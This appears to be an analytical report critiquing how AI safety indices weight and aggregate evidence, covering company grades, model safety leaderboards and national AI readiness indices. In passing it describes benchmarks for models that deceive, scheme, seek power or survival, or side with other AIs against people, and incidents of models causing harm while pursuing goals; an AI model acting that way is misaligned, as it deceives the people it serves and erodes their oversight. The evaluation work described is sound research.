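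In July 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to test whether its AI could help people cause biological harm. In December, the institute noted that Anthropic's latest assessment had no such trial, yet the company's Risk Assessment grade rose from C+ to B.

The Safety Frameworks grades are harder to explain, because Anthropic's and Meta's rose between December and July even though both companies weakened their frameworks. Anthropic's grade went from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pausing development if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In 2026 it replaced that promise with weaker conditions that depend on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta removed its rule that it would stop developing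 a model that reached the framework's most dangerous level.

Both companies had improved their frameworks in other ways. Anthropic promised regular outside reviews of whether it follows its procedures, and Meta described threats in more detail and added loss of control to the risks it covers. One reviewer could reasonably think these gains outweighed the lost promises, while another could think a detailed framework is of little use if the company can go ahead anyway. The domain grade averages such opinions, and readers see only that the frameworks got better.

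Four of the weaker companies, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, received an F in Existential Safety in all three editions. Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth between December and July, and the institute lists this rise as a key finding.

### Advice that takes "relatively modest effort"

The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes its advice to companies as ways to improve future scores with "relatively modest effort". Much of the advice is more demanding than that phrase suggests. For example, the index advises Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, and xAI to build a substantial safety team.

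The institute used the same phrase in July 2025, when more of its advice was about publishing documents. It urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only Anthropic had done so, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details of theirs in the survey. The institute also asked Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so by the following summer.

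It advised all seven companies in that edition to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the very advanced AI they hoped to build. By July 2026 none had produced one that reviewers found credible. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy but has not made it public.

A leading company followed the advice to publish a document, but no company followed the advice that mattered most for catastrophic risk. The index may not have caused either result. California law now requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, which could explain Anthropic's interest in whistleblowing. Companies may have no plan for controlling superhuman AI because nobody knows how to do it. If so, giving existential safety more weight in the index would not produce a plan.

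Companies do seem to care about taking part. In December 2025, the institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for completing its survey and advised Meta to do the same. Meta answered the next one. But xAI, which had answered before, did not reply in 2026, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its grade a little just by responding.

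### What the evidence leaves out

The institute acknowledges that it depends on what companies choose to disclose. It cannot check most of their claims and assumes that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little. When it scored the quality of whistleblowing policies, it gave zero wherever it found no information. DeepSeek and Z.ai each got zero for this reason. Some reviewers felt there was little to grade at such companies, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against staff.

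This treatment may be unfair to Chinese companies. In July 2025 the institute acknowledged that it was grading them on self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, even though China already regulated advanced AI more than the United States did. It has since given reviewers a guide to Chinese law, which may make the comparison fairer, but a grade can now partly reflect what a government requires rather than what a company has chosen to do.

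Reviewers did not always apply the new indicators evenly. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all do or seek military work, but that reviewers explicitly counted it only for Anthropic. One reviewer called Current Harms "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that its safety tests miss much of the damage AI can do, including psychological harm and the concentration of power.

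The strong correlation between domains could mean that careful companies are careful about everything, or it could partly be a halo effect. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This probably makes it easier for reviewers to be blunt, but it stops outsiders from checking how much reviewers agree or testing for a halo effect, as researchers did with ESG ratings.

None of the index's 37 indicators measures how well companies protect their models' weights from theft, an important precaution against catastrophe. If criminals or a foreign government stole the weights of a dangerous model, they could run it without the company's safeguards. The institute considers protecting weights critical, but companies rarely disclose what they spend on it, so the index instead covers how they assess the risk that their models will help with cyberattacks.

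## Safety leaderboards for AI models

The Future of Life Institute grades companies mainly on what they publish and how they behave, while safety leaderboards test the companies' models. A company can publish a careful policy on biological weapons and still release a model that gives people dangerous advice about viruses, and only a test of the model would reveal this. But the test wouldn't show whether the company protects its models' weights from theft or lets staff report dangers.

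### From test questions to a score

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses. In a typical safety benchmark, researchers send a model a few hundred harmful requests, and a program or another AI model marks each response as safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of safe responses. A leaderboard averages the scores from several benchmarks and ranks the models.

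Good results on minor risks can offset failures on catastrophic ones within a single benchmark, before its score is averaged with others. Suppose 190 of a benchmark's 200 requests concern petty fraud and 10 concern chemical weapons. A model that refuses every fraud request but helps with every weapons request scores 95 per cent, which beats the 90 per cent scored by a model that refuses every weapons request but helps with 20 of the frauds.

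In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those justify their severity levels. They criticise HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. They want benchmarks to estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, as engineers do. A chemical attack would then count for more than a fraud, though someone would still have to decide how much more.

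The review also found that 81 per cent of the 210 benchmarks test only for known risks, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. About two-thirds use tests that end after the model answers one request. Such tests are poorly suited to studying loss of control, where the concern is what an AI system does during a long task with access to other computers.

Models tend to do best on the risks that people have tested for longest. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 20 broad subjects. Nearly all did well on basic content, such as hate speech and privacy, and on safety in particular industries. They did much worse on risky autonomy, dangerous science and existential risk. Tong and colleagues think the gap exists because developers have trained models against the older risks for years, which is plausible, though they did not test it. An equally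 weighted average of the 20 subjects would give catastrophic and existential risk 5 per cent of the weight, and most of the rest would go to subjects where models already do well.

### Averaging six unlike tests

In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety launched its Risk Index, which averages scores on the same six tests that the institute reports under Current Harms. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes what the tests measure.

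| Test | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | The model gives useful answers to biology questions that could also help an attacker |
| Agent Red Teaming | Attackers can easily get around the model's safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | The model is overconfident on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | The model gives answers it knows are false when someone puts pressure on it |
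| Machiavelli | The model deceives and schemes in text-based stories |
| TextQuests Harm | The model takes intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest average at the launch, 33.6. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published results for six newer models, whose averages ranged from 34.8 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 69.3 for Mistral Large 3.

Each test has a stated weight of one-sixth, so a model that became 30 points less overconfident about exam questions would improve its average by 5 points. That would exactly offset a 30-point increase in its score for useful answers about dangerous viruses.

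The virology test influences the average more than its stated weight suggests, because its scores vary widely, from 42.3 to 100 among these six models. The squared correlation between the virology score and the average is about 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 average 33.3 and 34.0 on the other five tests, so virology accounts for about 7 of the 7.5 points between their overall averages. Someone who reads only this ranking therefore does learn something about catastrophic misuse.

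This may not last. Three of the six models already have the worst possible virology score or close to it. If every model scored that badly, the test would no longer affect the ranking.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index uses five evaluations to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The second rate is meant to penalize excessive refusal, because a model that refused every request would never help an attacker but would be useless to everyone else. The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests.

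Suppose a safety score were an ordinary weighted average, with 70 per cent of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 30 per cent on answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 60 per cent of harmless ones would score 86.6. A model that refuses 88 per cent and answers 88 per cent would score 88 and rank higher, although it helps with six times as many harmful requests. Someone worried about biological weapons should prefer the first model, but a business choosing a model for customer service might well prefer the second, and Artificial Analysis wants its index to help with such choices.

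Artificial Analysis initially limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, which keeps some unrelated subjects out of the score. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add these subjects later, and each addition could reduce the share of the score that concerns severe harm.

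Artificial Analysis also published a taxonomy of risks, developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and more than twenty other organisations. One of its five areas, "Content", includes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons alongside self-harm and child safety. If a future edition gave one grade per area, good results on self-harm could offset bad ones on weapons.

The first version of the index largely omits loss of control. Artificial Analysis introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals. But a model that refuses every harmful request can still behave this way when given a harmless task. The taxonomy's closest categories to this problem are deception and malicious use of software tools, and the company has left both for later.

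The index's tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do reflect realistic misuse. Artificial Analysis runs these models without the separate safety filters that a company might add to its own service, because an attacker could do the same.

### The worst case over versions of a question

EuroSafeAI, a research group, designed its Systemic Risk Index to show what an average can hide. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it grades four severe risks separately: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

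The researchers test each item in its original form, in four altered versions and in a more realistic scenario. They leave the original out of the score because models may have seen it during training. Users of the online dashboard can then choose between an average and a worst-case score. For a risk with $N$ items, where $s_{ij}$ is the model's score on version $j$ of item $i$ and the weights $v_j$ add up to 1, these are

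$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j v_j s_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j s_{ij}$$

Scores fell by between 14.8 points, for Claude Sonnet 5, and 36.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some fall was inevitable, because the minimum of a set of numbers is never higher than their average. Chance can also make the fall large. If a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of responding safely to each version, its average score is 90 per cent, but its worst-case score over five versions is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. The worst-case score is still useful for assessing misuse, because an attacker can also try five wordings.

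Worst-case scores are most useful for comparing models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. The realistic scenarios also show differences that single questions would not. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72.1 on the original questions and 51.5 in the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.8 to 90.7.

Some altered versions may have changed what the item was testing. A person compared 96 of them with the originals and judged that 83 per cent still tested the same harm, but the figure was only 67 per cent for manipulation items. The worst-case score will sometimes come from one of the faulty versions.

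Even in the worst-case setting, a good result on one risk can offset a bad result on another. This setting takes the lowest score among versions of the same item, but the overall grade is still an equally weighted average of the four risk scores. Anthropic's published scores of 85.7, 73.3, 75.4 and 59.8 average to its overall 73.5. The hypothetical Company A, with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 20, would still get 72.5.

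### Equal weight for unequal evidence

EuroSafeAI could instead report the lowest of the four risk scores as the total. But with its current benchmarks, the manipulation score would become the total for seven of the nine companies, and that score is a strange mixture of eleven benchmarks. They include tests of which political leaders a model favours, whether it goes along with revisionist history, and whether it notices a misattributed quotation. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page lists its earlier papers on several of these subjects. These subjects may be worth measuring, but missing a misattributed quotation is very different from manipulating a whole population.

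The loss-of-control score comes from a single benchmark of multiple-choice questions about the model's goals, such as whether it seeks power or its own survival, and about whether it would side with other AI systems against people. The model's answers may be a poor guide to what it would do. Yet this benchmark makes up a quarter of the overall grade, as much as the eleven manipulation benchmarks combined.

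Two graded benchmarks, HarmBench and SOSBench, cover CBRN weapons. HarmBench contains direct requests, while SOSBench contains requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice.

| | HarmBench | SOSBench | CBRN score | CBRN grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94.4 | 77.0 | 85.7 | A- |
| OpenAI | 96.2 | 68.6 | 82.4 | A- |
| xAI | 95.5 | 35.4 | 65.4 | B- |
| Google | 97.2 | 24.6 | 60.9 | B- |
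| Mistral | 18.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 | F |

Google's models scored higher on HarmBench than any other company's but only 24.6 on SOSBench, a contrast the B- hides. Five of the nine companies scored above 94 on HarmBench, so the benchmark adds about 47 points to each of their CBRN scores while barely distinguishing between them.

These grades measure whether a model will help, not whether it knows how. A third benchmark, which the researchers show but do not grade, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of weapons. Models that know less score higher, and every company scored below 10 out of 100.

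The researchers also report, but do not grade, how often models answer legitimate questions about computer security. Mistral's models, which came last overall, scored 98.8, while Anthropic's, which came first, scored 54.6. The nine companies rank on this test in almost exactly the reverse of their overall order, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Adding this kind of usefulness to the total, as Artificial Analysis does with its own tests, could change the ranking greatly.

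Users of the dashboard can open each risk to see the benchmarks behind it, but they may still misread the total score. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one total is not enough to call an organisation safe. The sample was small, and the researchers asked people whether they understood instead of testing them.

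Another project publishes separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, so readers can see which danger is growing fastest. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, all four indices reached record highs among models released over one year. The highest index rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 38 per cent for biological risk.

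### Safety scores that track general capability

A model can get a better safety score simply by being more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened with the models of the time. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put every test on the same scale. To give each model a single capability score, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

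| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Machiavelli | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

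Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely rose with how capable the models were. They warned that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice they called "safetywashing".

Their results also show a danger of composite scores. As models become more capable, their scores rise on tests of moral knowledge and fall on tests of dangerous knowledge, where knowing more lowers the score. An average of ETHICS and the biosecurity test might therefore hardly change while models learned more about biological weapons.

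How someone measures a property can matter as much as which property they choose. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers worked, later included an overconfidence test and the Machiavelli test in its Risk Index. At least two of the index's six tests are therefore of kinds that did not mainly reward capability in 2024.

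Among more recent models, too, greater capability does not always mean greater safety. When the Risk Index launched, Gemini 3 Pro led the Center's capability rankings but came ninth on safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and first on safety. Tong and colleagues found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 specialised for long reasoning was less safe on several measures than the standard version. In Emmerson and colleagues' average results, Grok 4.5 scored about four points below Grok 4.3, and GLM 5.2 about three points below GLM 5. These comparisons do not repeat the 2024 analysis, so they do not show how many of today's benchmarks track capability.

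The Systemic Risk Index lets users treat capability as a danger in itself. A slider on the dashboard combines the safety score $s$ with a capability score $c$:

$$\text{score} = s^{1-w}(100 - c)^w$$

The score depends only on safety at $w = 0$ and only on capability at $w = 1$. At $w = 0.5$, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 56.6, while a much less capable model, with a safety score of 50 and a capability score of 10, gets 67.1. The slider makes the tradeoff between safety and capability visible, but users have to decide what it should be.

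### Why the raters disagree

The Systemic Risk Index and the Future of Life Institute rate the same nine companies. Six of them also have a model with a recent Risk Index score. The last column of this table adds companies' safety framework ratings from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

| | Future of Life Institute (out of 4.3) | Systemic Risk Index (out of 100) | Risk Index (lower is safer) | SaferAI |
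|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 73.5 | 34.8 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 50.9 | 57.7 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 33.9 | – | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 59.3 | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 48.3 | – | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 59.6 | 47.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 31.6 | 60.2 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 17.9 | 69.3 | – |

The first two columns have a rank correlation of 0.75. Five companies hold the same place in both. Google DeepMind differs by two places, Meta by three, Z.ai by one and xAI by four, so the squared differences add up to $4 + 9 + 1 + 16 = 30$. With $n = 9$ companies and $d$ for the difference in a company's rank,

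$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{9 \times 80} = 0.75$$

The apparent agreement comes from the ends of the table, where both raters put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and DeepSeek and Mistral at the bottom. Among the five companies in between, the rank correlation is −0.5. Much of the disagreement concerns xAI, which ranks third on the Systemic Risk Index and seventh on the institute's. The correlation among the other eight companies is 0.88.

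The institute and the Systemic Risk Index measure different things. The institute marked xAI down for its conduct, including the sexual images that Grok produced, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The Systemic Risk Index covers only how models respond to tests, and xAI's models refuse dangerous requests more often than most. The Risk Index also tests models, using different benchmarks, and ranks the six companies it shares with the Systemic Risk Index in the same order, with xAI third. Both sets of model tests therefore disagree with the institute about xAI.

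SaferAI rates only what companies have promised in writing about catastrophic risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent. G42 came third with 24 per cent, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework.

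The scores measured whether a company's framework includes a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the document that would have contained them. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a more detailed policy without becoming any safer.

SaferAI's ratings also show that a high score in one area can offset a low score in another even when a rating leaves out fairness and privacy. The overall score gives equal weight to four parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Microsoft scored 7 per cent for identifying risks and 28 per cent for treating them, and got 18 per cent overall. xAI scored 22 per cent for identifying risks but only 5 per cent for treating them, and got 16 per cent overall. These parts depend on one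 another, since a company can hardly prepare for a risk it has not identified, and identifying a risk does little good if the company does nothing about it.

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another rater, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, whereas other raters also give credit for safety research and technical documents. Raters agree more when they assess the same thing. The institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses the same four headings as SaferAI, and the two rank the five companies they both rate in the same order, except for Meta and Google DeepMind. That difference might reflect changes to the frameworks, because SaferAI assessed earlier versions.

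Most of the disagreement about companies' rankings probably comes from differences in scope, since some raters test models, some read policies and some also judge conduct. Researchers have calculated how much scope contributes to disagreement among ESG ratings, but nobody can yet do the same for AI ratings because the raters share too few indicators and cover too few of the same companies.

Rankings also depend on which test a rater uses, especially for catastrophic risk. Google would rank at the top for refusing to help with biological and chemical weapons if the rater used only HarmBench, but near the bottom if the rater used only the virology test.

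## National indices of AI readiness and responsible AI

National indices grade countries, whereas safety leaderboards grade AI models and the companies that make them. Governments can test those models, pass laws about them and prepare for emergencies. Ministries and newspapers quote the national ranks, but most of these indices contain very little about catastrophic risk, often because their makers set out to measure something else.

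### What the indices set out to measure

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of how countries develop and adopt AI from indices of how responsibly they govern it. Two of the best-known indices, from Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), are in the adoption group.

Oxford Insights, a British firm that advises governments, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. In the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank 195 countries on how far their governments can use AI to benefit the public. Earlier editions measured only how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The researchers say that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use the index as a benchmark. The United States came first with 88.36 out of 100, followed by France with 80.81 and the United Kingdom with 77.75.

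The index has 69 indicators in six domains. The report does not give the domain weights, but readers can work them out from the published scores. The total scores of the top three countries match to within 0.01 points if the weights are 25 per cent each for AI Infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion, 15 per cent each for Governance and for Public Sector Adoption, and 10 per cent each for Policy Capacity and for Resilience.

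The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 economies on how easily they could adopt AI, using data up to 2023. It is a simple average of four domains: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF lists policymakers, journalists, think tanks and consulting firms among the index's users. NDTV reported that Singapore (0.80 out of 1), Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) were among the top scorers.

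The Global Index on Responsible AI is mainly about human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It compares 135 countries. According to the foreword to *Responsible AI* (2024), the first edition graded countries on human rights, responsible AI governance and the capacity to carry it out. It looked at legal and policy frameworks, government actions, and the work of universities and civil society. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) announced that the Netherlands came first.

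*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines AI development and governance by scoring 40 countries on four equally weighted domains: the level of AI development, the conditions for governing AI, the instruments of governance (such as strategies and laws), and how well governance works. China came first and the United States second. The same team's companion *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), published earlier that year, covers only safety and ranks the United States first, the United Kingdom second and China third. The researchers work mainly at Chinese institutes with government funding, so readers may question China's first place in the main index, but the companion shows no sign of favoring China.

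### Counting the indicators on catastrophic risk

Deciding which indicators concern catastrophic risk takes some judgement. The count below includes an indicator if its published description covers severe misuse, loss of control, testing of the most capable models, a government AI safety institute, or plans for an AI emergency. An indicator that also covers other subjects counts as "partly". The count excludes general measures of good government, even though they might help in a disaster.

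| Index | Indicators | Entirely about catastrophic risk | Partly | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 69 | no count | no count | Probably 10% at most |
| AI Preparedness Index | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | no count | no count | no count | no figure |
| AGILE | 43 | 0 | 2 | 3.5% |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 12 | 3 | 6 | 33% entirely, 42% partly |

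Iida and colleagues describe the domains of the Government AI Readiness Index without listing all 69 indicators. Resilience is the only domain whose description mentions preparing for new risks to national safety and security. It has a weight of 10 per cent, so such preparation likely accounts for at most 10 per cent of the total score. The true share is probably much lower, because Resilience also covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI.

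The IMF's list of indicators includes telephone lines, tariffs, the number of women who graduate in science and engineering, and the reliability of the post, which counts for 2.5 per cent of the total. The domain called "regulation and ethics" has only two indicators. One is business opinion on how well the law adapts to digital business models. The other combines government effectiveness with citizens' ability to hold their government to account. Government effectiveness may matter in a catastrophe, since it was among the best predictors of lower COVID-19 mortality in the pandemic index, but it does not measure what a government has done about AI.

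AGILE's two partial matches are a count of research papers on AI safety and security (1.7 per cent of the total score) and a measure of participation in international AI governance (1.8 per cent). The participation measure covers nine agreements and meetings, three of which deal mainly with AI safety: the declarations from the 2023 and 2024 safety summits in Britain and South Korea, and the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The 3.5 per cent in the table is therefore a generous estimate. Attending the network's first meeting is worth about 0.2 per cent of the total score, while the share of older people who use the internet is worth 1 per cent.

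AGILE gives a much larger weight, 12.5 per cent, to the number of recorded AI incidents, and more incidents lower a country's score. Nobody has yet recorded an AI catastrophe, so this indicator reflects privacy breaches, security failures and similar harms. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few recorded incidents involve long-term and systemic effects, and they write that governments need to anticipate such effects as well as deal with immediate harms. Their index still gives incidents more than seven times the weight of safety research.

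One of the ten main findings in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) was that countries had major gaps in making AI systems safe, secure and reliable. That could cover loss of control, but it could equally cover a welfare program that miscalculates benefits. The other findings included gender equality, workers' protection and linguistic diversity. The word "misuse" is also ambiguous. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* warned in 2026 that governments were failing to prevent misuse, and gave surveillance as its example. Someone who works on biological weapons would probably understand the word quite differently.

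### How much a testing institute is worth

In November 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable AI models. A list of national institutions that Zeng and colleagues published in February 2025 includes no such body for the Netherlands. The United Kingdom ranks third on the Government AI Readiness Index with 77.75, and the Netherlands ranks fourth with 77.18. These overall scores don't show how much, if at all, the institute raises Britain's score.

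| Index | Points out of 100 that the institute could add to the British lead |
|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | 0 |
| AGILE | About 0.2 |
| Government AI Readiness Index | About 1.7 |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | About 16.7 |

The IMF measures nothing that the institute would change directly. AGILE's indicator for AI governance bodies records only whether a country has set up or designated an agency to oversee AI governance, so a country that already has one gets no extra marks for a laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities. If Britain and the Netherlands both have such an agency, Britain's only direct gain comes from attending the meeting of safety institutes, which the Netherlands did not attend. The 0.2 points are calculated from the stated weights, before AGILE's statistical adjustments.

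On the Government AI Readiness Index, Britain scored 83.30 for Resilience and the Netherlands 66.61. If the institute explained that whole gap, it would add

$$0.10 \times (83.30 - 66.61) = 1.67$$

points to the British total. Digital public services matter more to this comparison. The Netherlands scored 94.01 for Public Sector Adoption and Britain 68.93, which is worth 3.76 points to the Netherlands and would offset the institute twice over.

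Even so, 1.67 points matter when countries' scores are so close. With the Dutch score for Resilience, Britain would score 76.08 in total and fall from third to eighth, behind the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore and China. A small weight can therefore affect a government's rank, at least near the top of the table. But the calculation assumes that the institute accounts for the whole Resilience gap, which is unlikely.

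The link between having a national AI safety institute and scoring well on Resilience is weak. Denmark has the highest Resilience score of all 195 countries, 90.01, but no institute on the 2025 list. The United States, which had one, came ninth with 78.28. Safety institutes do seem to count for something, though other things evidently count for more. Iida and colleagues mention the international network of institutes when they discuss East Asia's results, and Kenya, the network's only member in sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 18th on Resilience but 68th overall.

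Denmark has been ranked first in the world for AI resilience, but the *Global Index for AI Safety* places it 37th out of 40, with 19.1 points. The low score is a little unfair, because Denmark is in the European Union, whose AI Office supervises the most capable models for all member states. Zeng and colleagues mention the AI Office but do not list it among the member states' own institutions.

### Scoring national safety separately

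The *Global Index for AI Safety* is the only one of these measures designed to show how governments handle severe risks from AI. Its six domains are cybersecurity and AI incidents, national safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, safety research, international participation, and "existential safety preemption" (plans to prevent AI from destroying humanity). The weights given here assume that the six domains count equally, as the domains of the main AGILE index do.

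Seven countries scored above 60. Scores then fell to 40.2 for the Netherlands in 12th place and 27.9 for Argentina in 13th. The other 27 countries scored below 28. In the broader AGILE index, by contrast, a country that has done little about severe risks can make up for it with data centres, patents and public enthusiasm for AI.

A separate index still needs good indicators. Argentina ranks 13th because Zeng and colleagues count its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution. The source they cite is a government announcement about new tools to fight cybercrime. Using AI to catch criminals is very different from checking whether people can control AI. If the unit earned Argentina full marks for national institutions, it accounted for 16.7 of the country's 27.9 points, and Argentina would rank last without it.

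Other domains mix subjects in the same way. The index sorts safety papers into 13 topics, including privacy, bias, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and control of AI agents. A country could score well on safety research with many papers on privacy and none on control. Zeng and colleagues point out that most of the national laws that count towards the score deal with cybersecurity or information security. Most of the participation score comes from signing statements and attending meetings, which require very little of a government.

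The domain on existential safety makes up a sixth of the stated weight but hardly affects the ranking. Government planning accounts for 60 per cent of the domain, and every country scored zero on that part because the researchers found no government with a strategy. The remaining 40 per cent comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave AI companies for their existential safety strategies in 2024. Countries without a leading AI company get no points from this part. Britain gets credit for Google DeepMind's D because the company is based in London, although its owner is American. If a D earns a quarter of full marks, that adds less than 2 points to Britain's total.

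This makes the domain almost useless for ranking countries, but it produced the index's most important finding, that none of the 40 governments had a strategy for existential risk from AI. Readers can see that finding only because the researchers reported the domain separately. The data are from February 2025, and several governments have since changed their policies.

### Leaving out catastrophic risk for good reason

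An index of readiness to adopt AI need not measure catastrophic risk. The IMF explains that it focused on adoption, rather than on who leads in inventing AI, so that it could compare all economies. This makes sense because most of the 174 economies have no company building advanced AI, and nearly all of them would score zero on an indicator for testing advanced models.

AGILE matches each group of indicators to articles in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, so its subjects come from an agreement among governments. This gives the choice of subjects some legitimacy, but it also ties the index to what governments could agree on in 2021. The index is based on the idea that a country's governance of AI should keep up with its development of AI. By that standard, countries that build the most capable models should face tougher criteria for how they govern those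 models, but AGILE applies the same criteria to every country.

Oxford Insights has less excuse for giving severe risks a small place, because it chose to widen its index. Iida and colleagues argue that AI now creates problems "at a greater scale and severity", and that an index limited to public services would miss the government's role in reducing them. They also say governments wanted broad advice on how to respond to AI. A government that looks to its lowest scores for this advice will see a single score for Resilience, which covers everything from environmental effects to national security.

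Countries that only use other countries' AI can still prepare for a catastrophe. Kenya can't make an American company test its models, but it can plan for a cyberattack on its hospitals or a pandemic started with AI's help. Neither the IMF's index nor AGILE has an indicator for such plans, and the *Global Index for AI Safety* covers only strategies for existential risk in this area. An indicator on emergency plans would suit poor countries better than one on testing institutes.

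### When people read readiness as safety

The omission becomes harmful if officials or journalists take a high rank to mean that a country is protected. There are few documented examples of this, and the clearest ones concern ethics rather than catastrophic risk.

The IMF's "regulation and ethics" domain has caused the most confusion. DigiconAsia said the IMF uses "ethics" to cover values such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but none of these is among the domain's two indicators. ICTworks discussed the index alongside figures on how many countries lack AI policies and ethical guidelines, which the indicators also leave out. It also quoted the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, as saying that the world is most lacking in regulation and ethics. A survey of how well laws suit digital businesses is poor evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Fewer people would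 have made this mistake if the IMF had called the domain "legal adaptability and government effectiveness".

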